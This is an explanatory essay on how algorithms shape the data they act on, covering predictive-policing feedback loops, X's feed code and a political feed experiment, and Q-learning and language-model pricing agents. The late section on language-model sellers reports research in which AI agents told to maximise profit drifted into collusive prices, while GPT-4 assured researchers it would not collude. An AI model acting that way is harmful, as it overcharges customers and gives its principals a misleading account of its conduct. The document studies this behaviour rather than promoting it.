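Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. The best-known product, PredPol, is based on a published formula that fits on one line. The formula starts with a background rate of incidents for each area. For each recent incident, it adds an amount that shrinks over time, as in models of earthquake aftershocks. This is about as interpretable as software in public use gets. But the formula doesn't distinguish crimes that residents reported from crimes that officers discovered because the software sent them there.

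Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, isolated the problem with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning, somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the neighbourhood's true crime rate, and a discovery adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. Nobody records anything in the other neighbourhood that day.

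If the two neighbourhoods have exactly the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols between them is random rather than equal. It follows a beta distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The records can't correct an imbalance, because a neighbourhood that gets 80% of the patrols also supplies about 80% of the discovered crimes.

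If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, all the patrols eventually go to B. Starting from an even split, the next record has a 52.4% chance of coming from B. Once B has 52.4% of the records, that chance rises to 54.8%, and it keeps rising because B's chance of getting the next record is always higher than its current share. This can take a very long time, though. If we ignore luck, B's records would have to grow to about 31 billion times their starting number before B got 90% of the patrols.

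This happens faster when the gaps are wider and when the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of daily drug use in the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The busier neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in simulations of 1,000 days its share went to 100%.

Reports from residents make the loop much weaker, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rate, the paper's formula gives the busier neighbourhood a share of about 60%, which is still wrong but far from a runaway result.

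Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records. If patrols go to area A 90% of the time, the police should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in area B. When the researchers applied a filter of this kind to PredPol's input, its predictions fluctuated around the correct split. They didn't have to change the software, but they needed to know how the records were produced to find and repair the fault. However, their repair assumes that recorded crime tracks true crime, and they concede that considerable evidence contradicts this.

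A field experiment in Los Angeles gave less alarming results. Officers received patrol maps from the algorithm on some days and from a human analyst on others, at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested. On the algorithm's days, arrests and crime in the target areas both roughly doubled, and arrests per crime were unchanged or lower. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car theft, which are much less prone to the loop than drug arrests. Brantingham and colleagues add that they could not tell whether arrests were already biased under both kinds of map. An experiment that switches maps from day to day is also poorly suited to detecting a loop that builds up over years.

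Los Angeles dropped the PredPol software in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime, according to *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* (2026), from the think tank R Street Institute. The institute also reports that several people who wrote an earlier, favourable study of PredPol had a financial stake in the software.

The loop can produce different biases in different cities. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol with drug-crime records from Oakland, and it sent police disproportionately to minority and low-income neighbourhoods. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, ran a simplified version for 300 simulated days in Baltimore, using records of all types of crime. In some settings, the loop drifted towards over-policing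 White neighbourhoods. They also tested the older practice of sending police to wherever crime has clustered, and it had similar problems. PredPol was fairer on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. The Oakland and Baltimore simulations used different data and assumptions, so the difference in results may not be due to the cities themselves. It does suggest that nobody could have worked out the direction of the bias from the formula alone.

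### What if we also understood society?

A natural reply is that people can study society too. Someone who fully understood the model, the borrowers and the police officers would know both θ and D, and could calculate the effects.

This is correct, and it rules out the stronger claim that the effects of AI are unknowable in principle. Anyone who knows the model's prediction, the 5% baseline and the value of ε can fill in every number in the table of three towns. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the map well enough to simulate it can find a nearly optimal model without trying it on anyone.

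In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be accurate. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when somebody publishes the forecast p, with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where the outcome equals the forecast, so at least one forecast comes true after publication. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that an algorithm can efficiently find accurate predictions by making predictions and observing the outcomes, even if R is discontinuous and unknown, as long as predictions affect outcomes but not features.

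Still, even on this reply, an account of the model is not enough, and most of the explanation has to come from the account of society. In the setting of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the model affects people only through its predictions, so two models with the same predictions have the same effects, however different they are inside. Someone who understood the three towns perfectly could run the lender's model as a black box, see that it predicts 5%, and calculate all the default rates, while someone who perfectly understood only the model could not calculate any of them. Full interpretability would still help predict what the model does with inputs that nobody has tried.

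Because D is a function of θ, the account of society would also have to cover how people would respond to every model that somebody might deploy, including models that don't exist yet. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that finding the optimal model usually requires exploring the entire map. The basic theory simplifies this by assuming that a model produces the same distribution whenever anybody deploys it. But borrowers learn which features the lender checks, so an accurate account of last year's borrowers may be wrong about this year's.

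Perdomo's algorithm doesn't need such an account, but its drawback is that it learns about people's responses by causing them. A lender using it in the second town would find the stable prediction of 25% only as defaults rose towards that level.

Accurate predictions also don't guarantee a good outcome, or even an informative model. If predictions are completely self-fulfilling, a person given a default probability of p defaults with probability p. A model that predicts 50% for everyone is then perfectly calibrated, since half of them default. But it doesn't distinguish the people who will default from those who won't, and its average squared error of 0.25 is the worst possible here. Predicting 0% for everyone would also be accurate, and nobody would default. Perdomo proves in general that predictions can pass every such test of accuracy while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

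Even a complete distribution map would only describe what happens under each model, because the theory does not specify how a model changes the data. In the second town, it would show that 25% of borrowers default when the model predicts 25%, but not whether they default because they can't afford the interest or because other lenders see the prediction and refuse to refinance them. A cap on interest rates might help in the first case and do little in the second.

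## What did X's published feed code show, and what did an experiment on the feed show?

The social network X, formerly Twitter, offers two feeds. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which is the default, adds posts from other accounts and reorders all the posts. Researchers have studied the algorithmic feed by reading the code X published, and by randomly assigning users to one feed or the other and asking them about politics seven weeks later. These studies allow a comparison of the two kinds of explanation on one real system, although the published code falls well short of full interpretability.

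### The formula

Twitter first published its code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed it for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found a standard algorithm of the kind most large platforms use. For each post that a user might see, machine learning models estimate the probability that this user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

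score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives some of the weights used in the scores. A like counted half as much as a repost, a reply counted 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author answered counted 75 times as much.

Suppose the models make the following predictions about one user and two posts. (The probabilities are invented.)

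| Action | Weight | Holiday photo | Post about immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Reply | 27 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Score** | | **0.33** | **1.60** |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the post about immigration gets nearly five times the score because the user might argue with it.

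Narayanan noticed that the 2023 version of the feed's formula didn't predict whether a user would linger over a post, and approved, since people linger over many low-quality posts that they would never share. The version that X published in 2026 does predict lingering. That changes what the feed optimises for, and nobody outside the company could have been sure of the change without the code.

The code also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan says it is completely incorrect to conclude from this that subscribers reached two to four times as many people. In the example, if the photo's author pays and gets the full boost, the photo's score rises to 1.32. It still ranks below the post about immigration, so the boost makes no difference for this user. For a user who argues less, the post about immigration might score only 1.00,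 and the boost would then put the photo on top. That user might repost it to people who would otherwise never have seen it, and some of them might repost it again. The boost could therefore less than double a post's reach or more than quadruple it, depending on the post and the users. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and it would have had to run a test to find out.

The formula wasn't in the code. Twitter stored the weights separately because it adjusted them often, and it had already changed the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote. Twitter also didn't release the trained models or the data needed to train them, since releasing either would have violated users' privacy. Without the models, nobody outside the company could replace the invented probabilities in the table with real ones. Narayanan considers the data much more important than the code, because models trained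 on the same data by different methods usually behave more alike than models trained on different data by the same method.

### The releases of 2026

Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in 2022, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish a new version of the algorithm within a week and again every four weeks. X's engineers announced the release on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new system ranks posts with Phoenix, a neural network adapted from the language model Grok. X (2026) reports in its documentation that it removed every hand-designed feature and most of the hand-written rules. Phoenix predicts fifteen kinds of action a user might take, including following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post, and the last step is still a weighted sum of these predictions.

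This time X withheld the weights, citing security. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* points out that readers could see that a block counted against a post and a reply counted in its favour, but not by how much. X also left out Phoenix's parameters and training data. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, calls this unsurprising because the data are sensitive.

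Researchers interviewed in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) criticized the release. John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code "redacted" and said it gave the false impression that outsiders could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, said the release lacked the model the code needs to run. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, since a model can inherit bias from its data whatever else its designers do. Thickstun added that as neural networks take over more of the ranking, even X's engineers understand less of it. Mechanistic interpretability might help with that last problem, but it would require access to the trained network.

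X has since filled some of the gaps. On 15 May, it added a small, trained, two-layer version of Phoenix so that outsiders could run the ranking from start to finish without training a model. On 13 August, it published the weights it uses in production, along with the code that trains Phoenix and the code that hides certain posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists many of the weights. A like is weighted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, sharing a copied link 20, and a report −234. A reply counts five times as much as a repost, down from 27 times in 2023.

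Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that a single report cancels out 468 likes. The claim spread so quickly that X's developers added a correction the next day. The weight applies to the probability that a particular viewer will report the post. According to the developers' explanation, relayed by Antipov, that probability is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. If it is a thousand times lower, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Lazzaroni made a similar mistake when he described the 2023 formula to Engadget as a count of actual likes and replies, though it already used predicted probabilities. Even with the exact weights, a reader can infer little about what will rank highly without the predictions they multiply.

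According to Social Media Today, X said the August release should let people work out whether the platform is limiting their reach, whether the system is fair and why they see particular posts. The code can help with the questions about reach and particular posts, especially for users in a trial who can also download the labels X has attached to their accounts. But people worry about feeds mostly because reading them might change someone's opinions, and X didn't include that in its list.

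### Seven weeks on a different feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 4,965 active users in the United States. Four academics in Europe ran it in the summer of 2023, a few months after the first code release. They recruited the participants through the polling company YouGov. They had no help from X and didn't need any, because anybody could switch feeds in the app's settings.

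Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds, with equal probability, and paid them $2.50 for using it until a second survey about seven weeks later. About 85% said they had complied always or most of the time. The experiment measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759.

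| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

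(The first row is an average, because a participant could share some of the priorities and not others. Only people who gave their account names count towards the last row.)

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They were also less likely to cut down on their use of X. The individual estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the Trump investigations runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. With this many questions, a few differences would also appear by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the answers about policy and current events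 into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, a small but statistically significant shift (P = 0.004).

They found no effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. These estimates are close to zero and quite precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. Party loyalty may be harder to shift in seven weeks than an opinion about a current court case.

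Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. None of the three political measures moved by more than one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

### Why switching off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues paid some participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then classified the posts. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% in the chronological feed to 17.1% in the algorithmic one, while the liberal share rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

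The 2023 formula has weights for actions such as liking and replying, but none for a post's politics. The conservative tilt could have come from what users tended to react to, from the training data or from some other part of the system, and the published code isn't enough to determine which. It would be rash to attribute the tilt to Musk, because Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work by Huszár and colleagues, who found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

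While the algorithm was showing people these posts, some began to follow the accounts that posted them. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic one ended up following a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase was clearest for the accounts of conservative activists. Switching didn't significantly change how many participants followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

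The chronological feed shows posts from accounts a user follows, so an account keeps appearing there once the user has followed it. Gauthier and colleagues therefore compared what people saw, or would have seen, on their chronological feeds at the end of the study. Those who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts on their chronological feeds than those who had never switched. This is a feedback loop in which the algorithm's output changes whom users follow, and whom they follow shapes what they see later, with or without the algorithm.

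People who had used the algorithmic feed for a long time had presumably built up such lists before the study began. Switching the algorithm off removed the posts from strangers and changed the order of the rest, but didn't make anyone unfollow an account. The table fits this explanation fairly well, since on all three political measures, the people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up within two percentage points of those who had been on it all along.

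Another explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed may differ from other users and react differently to the same posts. In the experiment, they were slightly older, were more likely to have a college education and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the two groups on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they couldn't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger desire for control. The evidence on followed accounts also comes from fewer people, since only about half of the participants shared their account names.

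In an earlier and more famous study, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The political content these users saw changed substantially and they spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. The study tested only switching the algorithm off, so it can't rule out that the algorithm had already influenced users' politics in the years before. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no detectable effect on opinions, but switching it on changed them. We don't know whether the same is true of Facebook, because the platforms differ and nobody has run the corresponding experiment there.

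Studies in which people leave a platform provide some support, but it is indirect because somebody who deactivates Facebook stops seeing the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm's suggestions. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivation reduced political polarisation. In another experiment, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported support for Trump, although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

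Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to raise or lower posts in X's algorithmic feed that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. This changed how people felt about the two parties, which suggests that a feed's ranking can affect polarisation. So Gauthier and colleagues' result on polarisation applies to X's own algorithm compared with no algorithm, not to every possible ranking. Piccardi and colleagues did not need X's cooperation, because an extension can rearrange posts after X has delivered them.

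### What the trained models would have added

In 2023, the public could read the feed's code but did not learn from it how the feed affected opinions. Experimenters found that effect without seeing inside the algorithm. But Twitter had not released its trained models, so this was not a test of full interpretability, and it would be unfair to blame interpretability for the missing answers.

With the models and a record of the posts available to each user, researchers could have calculated both feeds for everyone in the study. They could have discovered that conservative posts ranked higher without volunteers using a browser extension, and they could also have worked out why. If conservative activists' posts scored well mainly because people were likely to argue with them, a lower weight on replies would have reduced the tilt, and researchers could have checked this by recalculating the feeds.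 The experiment compared the whole algorithm with no algorithm, so it can't show why conservative posts ranked higher or which part X's engineers would need to change.

The models might even have helped show that the algorithm gradually changes whom people follow, which turned out to be the step that mattered most. The 2026 version of Phoenix predicts whether a user will follow a post's author, and the August weights count a follow four times as much as a repost. A careful reader of that code could guess at this change, and someone who also had the full model could estimate how often it happens, as long as the model's predictions were accurate.

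But the models predict what users do on X because X trains them on records of those actions, such as follows and replies. The records don't include whether a user thinks the investigations into Trump are acceptable, so full interpretability would not have revealed the 5.5-percentage-point difference in that opinion. The distribution map for this system, if restricted to the data X collects, would also have left out the difference, so finding it required asking users.

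The experiment also has gaps, because it measured what happens when an individual changes feeds while everyone else carries on as before. Most other users were on the algorithmic feed throughout, and some of what they found there would have reached the comparison group through reposts, an indirect effect that economists call a spillover. If X abolished the algorithm for everybody, activists would lose part of their audience and might post differently, and news organisations might regain some of theirs. The overall effect could be larger or smaller than the sum of the individual effects, and an experiment with 4,965 people on a huge platform can't show which.

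The participants also all used X at least several times a month, and the effects are probably smaller for casual users. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats were largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. Gauthier and colleagues could have tested such differences with a larger sample if X had cooperated, and laws requiring platforms to give researchers data might make that possible in future. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports on a newer study of the feed.

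Both kinds of evidence also go out of date. X can change its algorithm at any time, even during a study, without telling the researchers. The experiment studied the 2023 feed, for which the public has the formula but no trained models. The much more detailed code from August 2026 describes Phoenix, which ranks posts differently, so the 2023 results may not hold for the feed people use now.

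## Can pricing programs that are fully understood still produce unexpected prices?

X published its code without the full trained models, so nobody could use the code to test what full interpretability would reveal. Some pricing programs are simple enough for such a test. Economists have built pricing programs whose whole decision rule is a table of a few thousand numbers. When two of these programs competed in a simulated market, prices settled well above the competitive level.

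### A table of expected profits

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. In each period, two sellers of similar products simultaneously choose one of 15 prices each. Each seller's program remembers only the two prices from the previous period. Each of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs is a state, s. The program's table has a row for each state and a column for each price, a, it could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, Q(s, a), is the program's current estimate of the total profit it will earn if it charges a in state s and chooses well from then on, with later profits counting for less.

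After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit it has just earned, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the row for that state. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the cell holds 6.00. The seller earns 0.30, and the highest number in the new state's row is 6.20. The bracket equals 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.19, so the cell rises to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.19, or about 6.03.

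The program usually charges the price with the highest number in its current row. In period t, it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), since it would otherwise learn nothing about prices that looked bad at the start. In the main experiment β was 0.000004, so the probability of a random choice was still two-thirds after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% after a million.

That is the entire program. It contains no instruction to cooperate or retaliate, and the two sellers could communicate only through their prices.

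### Two programs that learned not to undercut

In this market, each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, is about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both sellers would charge about 1.93. (Both figures come from Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, which uses the same market.) Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

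Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average Δ was between 70% and 90%. Δ measures how far profits rose from the competitive level toward the monopoly level, not how much prices rose. When both programs settled on the same price, a common one was 1.78, which is 21% above the competitive price. By the market's demand formula, each seller then earns about 0.323 per period, compared with 0.223 under competition and 0.337 under monopoly, so Δ is about 87%.

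At 1.78, either seller could earn 10% more for one period by dropping to 1.61, and its rival would earn 30% less. To find out why the trained programs didn't undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their tables again. From a starting price of 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Both then raised their prices, usually returning to where they started within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first lost more in the price war than it had gained.

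Economists generally reserve the word "collusion" for this pattern, in which sellers keep prices high because each would be punished for undercutting the other. When the forced cut was small, both programs went even lower in the next period before they recovered. Punishment explains this further drop more easily than a simple drift back to earlier prices would. Programs that had no memory, and so couldn't punish anyone, learned prices close to the competitive level, as did programs that gave no weight to future profits. Adding sellers weakened the effect but didn't remove it, with Δ falling from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

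### Why one program does not reveal the price

Calvano and colleagues knew what each program would do in every possible situation. But there is no general theorem for predicting whether two Q-learners will converge, let alone at which prices, so they had to run the programs to find out.

An even simpler program shows why reading one seller's rule isn't enough. Suppose a seller charges 1.80 if both sellers charged the same price last period, and 1.50 if they charged different prices. What it ends up charging depends on the rival and sometimes on the first period:

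| Rival | First price | What the program goes on to charge |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Either | 1.80, from the third period at the latest |
| Always charges 1.50 | Either | 1.80 and 1.50 in turn |
| Always charges 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 forever |
| Always charges 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.50 forever |

Two copies of this program even punish a price cut. If one drops to 1.50 for a period, both charge 1.50 in the next period and then return to 1.80. But nobody could tell from the rule alone whether customers will pay 1.80, because the rule doesn't specify how the rival sets its price.

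The same is true of the larger tables. Calvano and colleagues took programs that had finished learning and paired them with new partners that had learned in the same way but with other programs. Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%. The tables had not changed, so the high profits had depended on the pairings and not on the individual programs. The programs in the new pairs then adapted to each other in less than a tenth of the original time and recovered most of the lost profit.

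Researchers can learn even less from the code before training. Two sellers with identical code and settings ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the rest, they settled on different prices or cycled between several.

Anyone who had both finished tables could easily work out the market price by looking up last period's prices in each table, writing down the two new prices, and repeating. In 92% of sessions, all 225 starting points lead to the same long-run prices. But a firm normally has only its own program, and predicting the prices of a program that is still learning would also require knowing how customers respond and which prices the random draws will pick.

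### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these records for 2016 to 2018 to study pricing software. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how often each station changed its prices in a day, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. If at least two of these measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software was becoming widely available.

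Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. To account for this, Assad and colleagues used differences in adoption between brands. If a large share of a brand's stations had adopted the software, its headquarters had probably helped them do so, for reasons unrelated to any one station's manager. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised the average margin, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by about 9%.

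The software's effect on margins depended on a station's competitors. Stations with no competitor in their postcode had no measurable gain. In postcodes with two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, when both did. If the software had only forecast demand or wholesale costs better, we would expect a lone adopter to have gained too. An owner who studied the software on the day it was installed would have learned the same things about it whether margins later rose by 38% or stayed the same.

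The timing is also consistent with learning, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. By then, stations were more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

Later versions of the study reached similar results. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises one that identified adopters by four habits, including reactions to oil prices and the weather. It classified only about 20% of stations as adopters and estimated an average effect of 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted. In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) again found no increase in such markets unless every station had adopted.

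The count of adopters depends heavily on the test, as the gap between 30% and 20% shows. Nobody outside the companies knows what the software does. Harrington (2024) interprets the German case in terms of an outside developer, a2i Systems, whose product many stations used. Two stations with the same supplier might coordinate through it, rather than through separate programs learning to avoid price wars. Clark and Ershov say they can't tell from the data which stations shared a supplier, and that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand. The study is good evidence that the effect depends on who else adopts, but much weaker evidence that Q-learning or a similar method caused it.

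### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without being trained in a particular market, and its pricing rule can't be read from a table. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues used and told them in plain language to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods. The researchers repeated the profit goal in one version of the instructions and noted in another that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The first version led to substantially higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. Results with the newer GPT-5.2 were similar.

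Fish and colleagues found part of the cause without looking inside the model. The agents wrote plans each period, and some included warnings against price wars. When the researchers rewound a session and inserted such a warning, the next price was higher by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Inserting a plan to undercut lowered the price by about as much. These effects are small, so the warnings probably explain only some of the increase.

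The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it would not. That may be accurate if colluding means making an agreement, since the agents reached high prices without one. A cautious merchant could therefore get a reassuring answer and still end up overcharging customers.

The size of the effect varies between models. Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found that prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-focused instructions and 29% of runs with the other instructions. Telling the agents not to price anticompetitively reduced the problem. Deducting expected legal damages from their profits worked better, and adding another active seller worked best.

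In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the result depends on the sellers being alike. They used DeepSeek-R1 and varied each agent's patience by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
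| One patient agent, one Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Patient agents on a larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The patient agent got the same instructions whether its rival was patient, short-sighted or a Q-learner. When the rival was a Q-learner, the two never sustained collusion. But those runs lasted only 1,000 periods, and Q-learners usually need hundreds of thousands, so a longer run might have ended differently.

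Keppo and colleagues did not try to explain how the models arrive at their prices. They argue that high prices hurt consumers whatever process produces them, and that regulators can measure prices but can't yet interpret the models. That is a good reason to measure prices, but a new combination of sellers may need a new experiment. The table includes results that few people would have guessed, such as a third seller pushing prices up, and a difference in model size mattering much less than a difference in patience.

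In October 2026, two studies looked at more varied markets. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated a market of four sellers, testing 11 combinations of cheap models from four companies. When all four sellers ran the same model, Δ was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT sellers' prices drifted above even the monopoly price, driving away so many customers that the sellers earned no more than they would have under competition.

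These scores were a poor guide to mixed markets. Claude scored highest when competing against copies of itself, but markets that included Claude were less collusive than the models' scores would suggest, because it opened with lower prices and followed its rivals down. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in the same market, because they priced a few cents below it and it seldom responded. A regulator who tested each model only against itself would have misjudged both the prices in mixed markets and which models profited from them.

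The same model can also behave differently depending on how a firm sets it up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two arrangements. In one, the model saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a price every period. In the other, it saw a summary of its own past profits and gave a probability for each possible price, which the firm then used for the next 25 periods. When both sellers used the first arrangement, they kept prices high, even in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer, but when both used the second, they moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examined only the model and its instructions would miss part of the cause.

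### Design features that do predict prices

How a program learns still matters, and some features of its design help predict prices. For example, a seller whose program has no memory can't punish a rival's price cut, and anyone could find that out by reading the code.

It also helps to know whether a program learns from prices it didn't charge. A Q-learner updates only the cell it has used, while other programs also calculate what each alternative price would have earned. According to Lee's review of the literature, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that this difference determines whether prices end up competitive. This is probably because the calculation takes the rival's price as given. A program that has just charged 1.78 can calculate that 1.61 would have earned 10% more, but it doesn't account for the price war that would have followed.

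Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard learning methods against one another in a market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales. The market became competitive within 10,000 periods when both sellers learned from all possible prices, but took a median of 600,000 periods when neither did.

They also cite a mathematical proof about programs with "no swap regret". Over time, such a program could not have earned noticeably more by replacing one of its prices with another throughout, such as charging 1.70 every time it had charged 1.80. If both sellers' programs have this property, the sellers' average profits in this market must fall to no more than the margin from a single step on the price scale. The proof therefore makes it possible to predict a market-wide outcome from the programs' properties without running them.

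However, the proof applies only when both sellers have the property, and only to one kind of market. The experiments also had exceptions. Two copies of UCB, a common method that favours options it has tried less often, kept prices near the maximum. One seller that learned from all possible prices still ended up charging well above the competitive level when it faced a particular rival that didn't. Learning from untried prices also requires knowing how many customers each would have attracted, which real firms often don't know. So an analyst who knows the programs can sometimes predict prices if they also know who is competing and how customers choose.

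### Do the laboratory results carry over?

Some economists doubt that the Q-learners were colluding. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues, who showed that high prices can arise because programs explore too little to discover that undercutting would be profitable. The distinction matters because firms would presumably replace programs that missed easy profits, and prices would then fall. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to Asker and colleagues by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, argues that the result depends on how programs explore, and that those that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. The group's forced price cuts are good evidence for this in its own market, where undercutting was not profitable.

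A bigger problem is that the Q-learners were slow. With middling settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would take more than 230 years at a petrol station that changed its price ten times a day. Prices start to rise long before the programs settle. Firms could also train them in simulations first, but the experiment with new partners suggests that much of this training would be lost when the programs faced a real competitor. If the German software did learn to collude in about a year, it must have used a faster method than Q-learning, which is the method economists understand best.

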